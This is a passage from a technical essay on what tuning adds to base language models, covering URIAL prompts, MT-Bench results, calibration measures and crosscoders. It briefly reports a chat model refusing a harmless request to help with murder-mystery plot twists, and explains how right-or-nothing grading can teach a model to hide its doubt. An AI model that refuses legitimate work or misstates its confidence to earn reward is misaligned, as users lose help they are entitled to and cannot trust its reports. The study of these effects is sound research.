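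Lin and colleagues designed URIAL, the best-known prompt of this kind, as a low-compute substitute for tuning. It begins with a system prompt, a general instruction that describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, followed by three example questions with answers. The questions are about common types of renewable energy, ways a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers restyled the answers to open with a greeting, number their points where that suits the question, and close with a friendly summary or reminder. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every question.

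They tested it on the same 1,000 prompts they used in their token comparison. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful prompts for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 |
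| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |

Human annotators who compared answers from the first two pairs also leaned towards the prompted base models, but they called 71 to 75 per cent of the comparisons a tie.

Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template. Unstyled examples raised the average only to 3.18, and examples selected for each question from a set of 800,000 raised it to 3.72, so URIAL's style mattered to the judges.

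The largest change was in safety, where URIAL raised Llama-2-7b's score from 1.57 with the bare template to 4.29. Llama-2-7b-chat scored 5.00. The prompted base model and the chat model differed by no more than 0.12 points on each of the other five aspects, so almost all of the remaining gap was in safety. That gap came mostly from the choice of prompt, since a longer version with five more examples, one of them about safety, scored 4.97. An outsider who tried only the shorter prompt might conclude that safety was the main thing Meta's tuning had added.

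### A control that contains part of its target

Lin and colleagues adopted the system prompt from Llama-2-chat, one of the tuned models in their comparison. It forbids harmful content and allows the assistant to reject controversial topics. The example about torture is a refusal. Its answer includes "sorry", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", which all appear among the shifted tokens in their earlier analysis, and they included such words deliberately. They modelled the numbered lists on ChatGPT and similar assistants, and suggested that those assistants favour lists because their reward models had learned that preference from human feedback.

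This is a serious flaw for an outsider who wants to infer what the feedback rewarded. If raters rewarded lists, the prompt leads the base model to write lists too, and the comparison shows no difference in lists. The flaw doesn't weaken the claim that URIAL was meant to support, which is that a base model can act as a good assistant without tuning.

The safety scores have the same problem. They show that Llama-2-7b can refuse when a prompt tells it to and demonstrates how, but an ordinary assistant role has a much weaker effect. Plain examples raised its safety score only to 1.97. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the same base model on the 1,000 examples of LIMA made it slightly more toxic. The refusal demonstration may matter less in larger models. Llama-2-70b scored 4.88 for safety with only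 the system prompt and the renewable energy example, compared with 1.50 with the bare template.

A leak of this kind makes the remaining difference between the models too small, so any difference that still appears deserves more attention. Lin and colleagues describe a user who wants a good twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70b-chat declined to help, while the base model with URIAL listed ten twists, even though its prompt encouraged caution. Tuning may therefore have added a tendency to refuse too often. But this is a single example, and the chat model also had a cautious system prompt.

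### The reassessment on MT-Bench

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models prompted with URIAL against their official tuned versions. One was GPT-4-Base, which they accessed through an OpenAI programme for researchers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the nine pairs.

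| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both answers, the tuned version scored higher in all nine pairs, by 8.99 to 6.50 for GPT-4. On first answers, URIAL scored higher only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their tests.

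Follow-ups account for four fifths of the GPT-4 gap. URIAL contains no example of a follow-up, so Zhao and colleagues added one to each of its three conversations, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. In a separate test, they kept the original three conversations unchanged and added three new two-turn conversations in a separately marked group. This raised the score to 6.71 and closed more than half of the gap to the tuned version, so part of that gap also came from the prompt's lack of follow-up examples.

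Adding more single-turn examples helped less. First answers stopped improving at 10 to 30 examples, although Llama-3.1-8B can fit more than 200 in its context. Follow-up answers got worse, and eventually fell below those of the base model with no examples.

Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the one that scored best on MT-Bench with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This closed about two thirds of the first-answer gap for Llama-3.1-8B and about half of it for Mistral-7B-v0.2. The result shows how much of the gap a prompt can close, but the search is a small round of preference optimisation, since it keeps the examples that lead to the highest scores from the judge. A researcher who used the winning prompt as a control would be subtracting GPT-4-Turbo's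 preferences from those of the unknown raters.

Some of URIAL's apparent success comes from how researchers pick tokens. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated words, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The unprompted model's score depended heavily on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent, while the tuned model's score hardly changed. Sharpening would have this effect, since a model that puts little probability on poor tokens seldom samples one. If a researcher samples both models at a high temperature, part of the remainder will reflect this robustness rather than any particular habit.

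In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on the kind of single-turn examples they had used in prompts. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, fine-tuning and prompting gave almost identical first-answer scores up to 50 examples. On follow-ups, fine-tuning improved scores while prompting lowered them, and with 4,000 examples the fine-tuned model almost matched the official tuned version. SFT alone, without preference feedback, can evidently produce a large remainder on follow-ups. This limits the use of a prompted base model as a stand-in for a missing SFT checkpoint when computing log ratios, because the two may behave alike on first answers after a few dozen examples but diverge on follow-ups.

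### The range of answers

Average quality reveals little about which habits tuning changed. Lake and colleagues measured something more specific, the variety of a model's answers to the same open-ended question. They compared Llama-2-7b alone, the same model with URIAL, and Llama-2-7b-chat on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 requests for advice or information. For each question, they sampled five answers, reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, and calculated the share of two answers' combined stems that appeared in both. A higher score means less variety.

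On the controversial questions, the score was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. On the other set, it was 0.11, 0.24 and 0.34. The prompt accounts for about a third of the loss of variety on the controversial questions and over half on the other set. Tuning may have added the remaining uniformity, but any process that sharpens the model would add it, whether or not raters liked uniform answers.

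Lake and colleagues argue that less was lost than these scores suggest. In terms they take from earlier work, a model has distributional pluralism if its answers differ from one sample to the next, and Overton pluralism if a single answer presents several reasonable views. The base model usually answered a controversial question with a plain yes or no, which could vary between samples. The chat model tended to give both sides every time, and its answers averaged 412 words, against 37 for the base model. When they used GPT-4 to look for content that the base model offered and the chat model omitted, most of it was in answers that GPT-4 rated unhelpful. That finding depends on GPT-4's standard of helpfulness, which may match the raters' because GPT-4 is itself a tuned assistant.

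They then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers, taking the best match among five samples for each question. On the controversial questions, the base model's overlap with a chat answer was 0.11 on its own, 0.24 with URIAL, and 0.26 when the chat model had written the answers in the prompt. The most successful prompt also included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, and reached 0.31. Two chat answers to the same question overlap by 0.36 on average. On the other set of questions, these last two figures were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.34.

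Lake and colleagues conclude that the base model's range covers the chat model's answers. Their results are reasonable evidence that a base model can produce such answers, at least for models of this size, but the best prompt gave away much of the content. They also compare the best of five prompted answers with an average pair of chat answers. The average prompted answer on the controversial questions scored only 0.25. A base model can be capable of behaviour that is far from what it usually does, and outsiders mostly want to explain why the usual behaviour changed.

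### Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

URIAL's first results seemed to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mainly teaches a model which format to use. Chen and colleagues checked this separately for each type of behaviour, using Llama-2 at two sizes. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the tuned model's improvement over the base model was recovered by URIAL.

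| Improvement | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer toxic answers | 100% | 100% |
| Fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests | 89% | 94% |
| More truthful and informative answers | 21% | 56% |
| More correct answers in school maths | 6% | 43% |

Safety has the best-documented reward, since Meta's report on Llama 2 describes a separate reward model for it, yet it leaves almost no remainder. Inferring the feedback target from the remainder would instead suggest that Meta's raters cared mostly about arithmetic. The remainder also depends on how well the base model uses a prompt, since the larger model in the table recovered far more of the maths.

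As another control, Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the base model, which turns its final activation into logits, to imitate the chat model. This removed the toxic and harmful answers entirely and recovered an average of 58 per cent of the improvement in maths. On one bakery problem, the altered model set out the steps as neatly as the chat model but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues think such errors suggest that tuning changes more than style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) reach a similar view from fine-tuning experiments in which reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

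Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to have an ability before tuning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how complex a task is for a given model, instead of treating the ability as present or absent. They define this complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, where the program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. A prompt counts as such a program. They compress it with the model's own predictions, so a token with a probability of one in eight takes three bits and a predictable phrase takes almost none. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so each program they find only sets an upper limit on the task's complexity.

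Very short programs were enough to bring out some abilities. The three base models in the study, from the SmolLM3 and Olmo3 families, solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. For Olmo3-7B, prompts were the best of the very short programs, but their gains were modest. Reaching its top score took about five million bits, in programs that carried training data or new weights. After tuning, the same model gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits.

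On this account, tuning greatly reduces the effort needed to elicit existing abilities. However, the developers had included training data for the maths test in the tuning, which may explain part of the reduction. SFT alone might also have produced the difference between the two models, without any preference training.

### How to use the control well

The people who write the control prompts should not have seen the tuned model's answers or any list of words it uses unusually often. This is difficult because anyone who has used a chat assistant knows how one writes. Older human writing is a safer source of examples, such as replies from a library enquiry desk or a question-and-answer forum from before 2022. The instructions should describe the task of answering questions without specifying tone, layout or grounds for refusal.

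One prompt is not enough, because changing the prompt can change individual scores a lot while the average stays about the same. When Lin and colleagues tried a second set of three examples on Mistral-7b, the average went from 4.63 to 4.64. When they went from three examples to eight on Llama-2-7b, the average rose by only 0.04, but the safety score rose by 0.68. Several people should therefore write prompts independently and finalize them before anyone runs the comparison. Both models should answer the same questions, including follow-ups, under the same decoding settings, and the tuned model should have no extra system prompt.

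The researcher should then measure how often a particular behaviour occurs, because a quality score mixes many behaviours with the judge's taste. In an example with invented figures, the tuned model opens 40 per cent of its answers with a compliment to the questioner. The base model does so in 3 to 9 per cent of its answers under five independently written prompts, and in 85 per cent under a sixth prompt that includes an open request for compliments. The 85 per cent shows that the base model could already produce compliments, so tuning did not have to teach them. Judging by the first five prompts, the job of answering questions accounts for at most 9 of the 40 percentage points, which leaves 31 to 37 to trace to a training stage.

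If the five prompts had produced compliments in 35 to 45 per cent of answers, there would be no clear remainder to attribute to preference training. The raters might still have liked compliments. The base model might also have learned the habit from assistant dialogue in its pretraining text, and even the most carefully written prompt can bring that habit out.

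## Calibration before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Base models often come close to this on multiple-choice questions, while the assistants made from them tend to be overconfident. This difference does not show that raters preferred confident answers, because SFT could have the same effect without any feedback, and so could preference training that rewarded something else.

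### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher asks N questions with known answers, sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence (usually ten), and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a tuned model answers 100 questions with two options each. The figures are invented, and empty bins are left out.

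| Average confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 13.4 | 5.36 |
| 89.3% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 19.3 | 5.79 |
| 99.6% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 9.6 | 2.88 |

The ECE is 14.0 percentage points, all of it from overconfidence.

A well-known weakness of ECE is that a model can score zero even when its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The model in the table got 72 questions right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had reported 72 per cent confidence every time. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does not have this problem. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.207, and a model that always reported 72 per cent would score 0.202. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy in each row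 (60, 70 and 90 per cent) would score 0.186.

Some studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount.

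Even ECE figures are hard to compare across studies. Some researchers count only the probability of the option the model chose, and others count the probability of every option. The choice of bins also affects the result.

### Where the confidence comes from

With access to logits, a researcher can read the model's probabilities for the answer letters A, B, C and D directly. Without logits, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. This also works for free-form answers if the researcher groups those with the same meaning. The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is and record the percentage or phrase it gives. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) makes extensive use of a mixed method called P(True), in which the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it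 is true, and reads the probability of the reply "True".

These three measures of confidence can differ, and the difference matters for inferring what the feedback rewarded. Human raters could have directly rewarded only the confidence that the model puts into words, because they compare texts and do not see token probabilities. A rater could prefer "It is certainly Canberra" to "I think it is Canberra" without knowing whether the model gave that answer a probability of 0.70 or 0.95.

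### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, so even a base model's good calibration depends on the format.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. It looked badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this adjustment could not fix.

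Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the tuned model was clearly worse. Because the plots cover only the model before and after the whole tuning process, they can't show how much of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

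Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tuned a model themselves to measure the effect of each stage separately. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of questions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Calibration got worse with each pass through the data. Fine-tuning on the same number of human-written conversations harmed calibration less. They then trained the Alpaca model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward model trained on answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Three rounds of PPO did not significantly worsen calibration further.

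The comparison is uneven, so it is weaker evidence that SFT is to blame than it appears. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They had found that LoRA also prevents most of the damage when used for SFT. So they compared full SFT with a restricted form of preference training, which also started from a model that was already overconfident.

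### Sharpening and temperature

Dividing the logits by 2.5 is the same as setting the sampling temperature to 2.5. This can repair a model's calibration by reversing an earlier scaling of the logits. For example, if the base model gives two options 70 and 30 per cent, the odds are 2.33 to 1. Multiplying the logits by 2.5 raises the odds to the power of 2.5, which makes them 8.32 to 1, or 89 per cent for the first option. Dividing the new logits by 2.5 restores the original 70 per cent. If the remaining 30 per cent had been split equally between three options, the same multiplication would have raised the first option from 70 to 98 per cent.

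The tuned model in the table above is a base model sharpened in this way. The base model's confidences were 60, 70 and 90 per cent, which matched its accuracy. A temperature of 2.5 would bring the tuned model's ECE back to zero without changing which option it ranks first on any question.

Preference training can sharpen a model without rewarding confidence. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent on some type of question. If the model has no other information about which answer is right, the answers' expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. At the optimum of preference training, the odds of the model giving the likelier answer become 2.33 × exp(0.4/β). With β at 0.31, it gives that answer 89 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, this rate approaches 100 per cent, because always giving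 the likelier answer earns more reward on average than giving it 70 per cent of the time.

The same happens with any reward that tends to be higher for answers to which the model already assigns high probability. One exception is a reward that scores the model's stated probability against the outcome, as the Brier score does, because the model then gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual estimate.

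### Four explanations

The loss of calibration could therefore have at least four causes, and the table lists an observation that would help identify each. The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

| Explanation | Observation in its favour |
|---|---|
| The feedback favoured confident answers | Stated confidence rises during preference training, even on questions where token probabilities stay the same |
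| Preference training sharpened the model, whatever it rewarded | Token probabilities lose calibration during preference training, and a single temperature restores it on several kinds of question |
| SFT | The SFT checkpoint is already overconfident |
| The chat format | The tuned model is well calibrated when it answers without the chat template |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. The test of the chat format is the easiest for outsiders to run because it is the only one that doesn't require a checkpoint from between SFT and preference training.

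### The chat format

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense ran that test on six pairs of models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and counted the model's probability for every option. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
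|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, tuning added 13.1 points and the template a further 2.7, so the template cannot be the main cause of the increase. However, it accounts for about half of the increase in the two Llama models and almost none in Qwen3 4B.

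They then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They gave each tuned model a question and a proposed answer, put the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with phrases such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

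The researchers put each of the four options separately in the assistant's turn, including options the model would hardly ever have chosen. The effect therefore doesn't arise simply because models tend to produce answers they assign high probability. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had reason to give that answer.

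Raters may have rewarded assistants for standing by their answers, but the experiment cannot show this. A model learns to interpret a chat template only through tuning, usually during SFT, before preference training begins. The extra confidence could have come from SFT conversations in which the assistant seldom doubts what it has just said.

### SFT and preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute poorer calibration after tuning to preference collapse, the tendency of preference-trained models to concentrate probability on one answer. If 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected their views would give A 70 per cent of the combined probability of the two answers, but preference training tends to give it a larger share.

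One study measured ECEs of 14.2 to 20.1 points in four tuned models. These figures are not typical, because the researchers chose the models for their poor calibration. Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used a version that the Allen Institute for AI had tuned for its Tulu project.

Vicuna-7B-v1.5, one of the four models, also complicates the explanation. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a product of preference training, but according to Lin and colleagues it had only SFT. If that is right, its own training cannot have included the preference training that would explain its ECE of 14.2 points, though it may have learned overconfidence from another assistant.

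SFT sometimes improves calibration. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, and the models' ECEs fell to between 2.4 and 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller improvement on MMLU, where one pass through the human-written conversations improved LLaMA's calibration but further passes undid the gain. The effect of SFT evidently depends on the examples and on how long the training lasts, so an outsider who knows only that a developer used SFT cannot predict how it changed calibration.

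### Whether one temperature is enough

If tuning only sharpened a model's probabilities, a single temperature would correct its calibration on every kind of question. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to each of three tuned models using correct answers from MMLU. The ECE fell from 10.8 to 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7 to 2.3 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 23.8 to 5.2 for Gemma-3-27B, a reduction of about 78% to 86%.

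Xiao and colleagues had less success with their four models. They fitted the temperature on a mixture of three benchmarks and tested it on new questions from the same mixture and on a different benchmark, ARC-Challenge. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Tuned model | Same mixture | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 19.5 → 11.3 | 12.1 → 6.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 → 6.0 | 8.5 → 2.2 |
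| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 → 8.0 | 13.2 → 9.9 |

For Olmo 2, the adjustment removed more than half of the error on familiar questions but only about an eighth on the new benchmark, so something besides uniform sharpening must have happened to that model. The adjustment may have worked so well on three evaluations in 2022 because the preference training was comparatively light, as Kadavath and colleagues suspected.

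The changes in accuracy also show that tuning did more than sharpen the models' predictions. Sharpening multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged, so a model that tuning had only sharpened would choose the same options as its base. In the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, tuning without the template raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. For Gemma 3 4B the gain was 7.5 points, so its first choice changed on at least 7.5 per cent of the questions.

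To compare the two kinds of change, Luo and colleagues applied the network's last step, which turns activations into logits, to the activations at earlier layers. This gave them provisional option probabilities at each layer. When Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version chose the same option, these probabilities stayed close throughout, but the tuned model ended up more confident, which is consistent with sharpening. When the two models chose different options, their probabilities were close in the early layers and then split sharply at an intermediate one.

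An outsider who treats the base model's confidence as the correct level has to separate the questions on which the base and tuned models agree from those on which they disagree. Luo and colleagues chose a temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on all questions, and the ECE fell only from 10.8 to 10.3 points. An earlier method that uses only the questions on which the models agree reached 7.8. Where they disagree, the base model gives little probability to the tuned model's answer, often because tuning has corrected a mistake. Matching the base model on those questions would lower the tuned model's confidence in answers that it now gets right.

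### Sensitivity to wording

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measured confidence by repeated sampling. They asked Llama-2-7b and its chat version 1,000 questions from each of two collections, drew 12 answers per question, and treated widely varying answers as a sign of low confidence. In some runs they used the same wording for all 12 answers, and in others they spread the answers over as many as six paraphrases of the question.

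With a single wording, the AUROC on the trivia collection was 87.5 per cent for the base model and 79.2 per cent for the chat model. Using six paraphrases raised the chat model's AUROC to 83.6 per cent but hardly changed the base model's. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, although AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the share was 34.0 per cent for the base model and 38.0 per cent for the chat model, compared with about 16.7 per cent for a model unaffected by wording. They suggest that tuning may make a model overfit to particular wordings.

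Sharpening could explain at least part of both results. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of 55 per cent under one wording and 45 per cent under another. The wording then accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in its answers. Multiplying the logits by 2.5 changes the probabilities to 62 and 38 per cent, and the wording's share of the variance rises to 6 per cent. A fully sharpened model would always give one answer to the first wording and the other to the second, so the wording would account for all of the variance, even though the model's preferences had not changed direction.

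Twelve samples are also too few to rank a very confident model's answers by certainty. If the base model gives the likelier answer 80 per cent of the time on one question and 90 per cent on another, the chances of drawing that answer in all 12 samples are 7 and 28 per cent. After sharpening, the probabilities are 97 and 99.6 per cent and the chances rise to 69 and 95 per cent, so the two questions would usually look equally certain. AUROC could fall for this reason alone, so the lower figure for Llama-2-chat is weak evidence about what its raters liked.

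### What a change in calibration can establish

Overconfident token probabilities show that tuning concentrated the model's answers, but they are very weak evidence of what the feedback rewarded. If tuning only multiplied the logits by 2.5, the log ratio of each answer's tuned probability to its base probability would equal 1.5 times the log of its base probability, plus a constant. Interpreting that log ratio as a reward would imply that raters liked answers that were already likely under the base model. However, a reward for correct answers could produce the same pattern, and so could SFT with no reward at all.

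Stated confidence is more promising, because raters can see it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their models for a separate percentage for each of the four options. The average ECE rose from 39 points in the base models to 61 in the tuned models with the chat template. Both figures are high because only one option in four is right, and a model that gave every option 90 per cent would score 65. The rise fits the idea that feedback favoured confident wording, but there were no SFT checkpoints to show when it happened. Even a rise during preference training could be a by-product of rewarding correct answers. If a grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average, and a model can learn to stop expressing doubt even if no one prefers a confident tone. As with single words such as "However", settling the question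 requires scoring answers that differ only in their wording.

For most outsiders, sharpening is more useful as an explanation to rule out when they study other habits. Kadavath and colleagues mention earlier work in which preference-trained models had gender bias scores very similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature. Someone who compared the models at the same temperature could have attributed the difference in scores to raters' preferences about gender.

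In the earlier example, the tuned model opens 40 per cent of its answers with a compliment, and the prompted base model does so in 9 per cent. If the base model used a single plain opening the other 91 per cent of the time, multiplying the logits by 2.5 would reduce compliments to 0.3 per cent, so sharpening could not explain the increase. But if the 91 per cent were spread evenly over 91 different openings, the same multiplication would raise compliments to 73 per cent. The researcher can check which case is closer by sampling the prompted base model at a temperature of 0.4, which multiplies its logits by 2.5, and at a few other low temperatures. If compliments stay near 9 per cent at all of them, sharpening is an unlikely cause, and the researcher can then investigate whether SFT or preference training added the habit.

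## Crosscoders trained on base and chat models

Researchers who study a model's outputs, through token probabilities, prompts or calibration, have to decide beforehand what to ask. If they never ask for song lyrics, for example, they won't notice that tuning changed how the assistant treats copyright. A crosscoder instead compares the activations of two models and sorts them into a long list of concepts, some of which appear in only one model. Researchers can then read through those concepts without having guessed them in advance.

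### Sparse dictionaries

At each layer and token, Google's small model Gemma 2 2B computes an activation of 2,304 numbers, which are seldom meaningful on their own. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. A model can represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions if only a few are present at once. Researchers call this superposition.

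A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and sums the results to rebuild the original activation. Each number in the list, together with its direction, is called a latent. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. Ideally it stands for one concept, but some latents respond to several unrelated things.

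### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that describes its own results as preliminary. It extends the sparse autoencoder to several layers, or several models, at once. For a base model and a tuned model, the encoder reads both activations for the same token and computes one number for each latent j:

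fⱼ = max(0, uⱼ · h_base + vⱼ · h_tuned + constant)

Here h_base and h_tuned are the two activations, and uⱼ and vⱼ are learned weights. The decoder has two directions for each latent, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the tuned model:

reconstruction of h_base = Σ fⱼ bⱼ + constant

reconstruction of h_tuned = Σ fⱼ cⱼ + constant

A latent therefore has the same activation in both models, but it can affect each reconstruction differently. If a concept exists only in the tuned model, bⱼ should shrink to zero, because the base model's activation doesn't contain that concept.

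Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps most latents inactive:

λ Σ fⱼ (|bⱼ| + |cⱼ|)

The bars denote the length of a direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called an L1 penalty, and a crosscoder trained with it is an L1 crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues chose to add the two lengths, rather than take the length of both directions joined into one vector, because the sum makes latents that belong to one model stand out. Suppose cⱼ has length 1 and bⱼ has length 0.1. Removing bⱼ reduces the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so penalizing the sum pushes small directions to zero much harder.

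To sort the latents, researchers use the relative norm difference:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (|cⱼ| − |bⱼ|) / max(|cⱼ|, |bⱼ|)]

A latent's relative norm difference is 0 if only the base model has a direction for it, 0.5 if both models' directions are equally long, and 1 if only the tuned model has one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies latents as base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. A chat-only latent's direction in the base model can therefore be up to a fifth as long as its direction in the tuned model.

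### False chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which an L1 crosscoder can label a latent chat-only although the base model has the concept too.

One of these is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. The relative norm difference should be 0.85, which is below the chat-only cut-off of 0.9. But the crosscoder is also trained to keep a penalty low, and this shrinks each latent's contribution. With squared errors and a penalty of weight λ, the contribution that minimizes the total loss is the concept's true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. If λ is 0.6, the contribution to the tuned model falls from 1 to 0.7 and the contribution to the base model falls from 0.3 to zero. The relative norm difference is now 1, so the latent counts as chat-only. The concept is still present in the base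 model's activations, but the crosscoder has left it in the reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent an apology with the same direction of length 1. A single shared latent with an activation of 1 adds λ(1 + 1) to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with an activation of 1, add the same amount, λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1). The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss is the same whether the crosscoder learns the shared latent or the split pair.

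The L1 loss may even favour splitting a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. Suppose both models represent apology when given a letter of complaint, only the base model does so when given a certain kind of novel, and only the tuned model does so after a dangerous request. An accurate dictionary needs three latents, one for each situation. An L1 crosscoder gets the same loss with two, one for every case in the base model and one for every case in the tuned model, which frees a latent for something else. The tuned model's latent then looks chat-only, even though the base model also represents apology whenever it is given a letter of complaint.

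### Latent scaling

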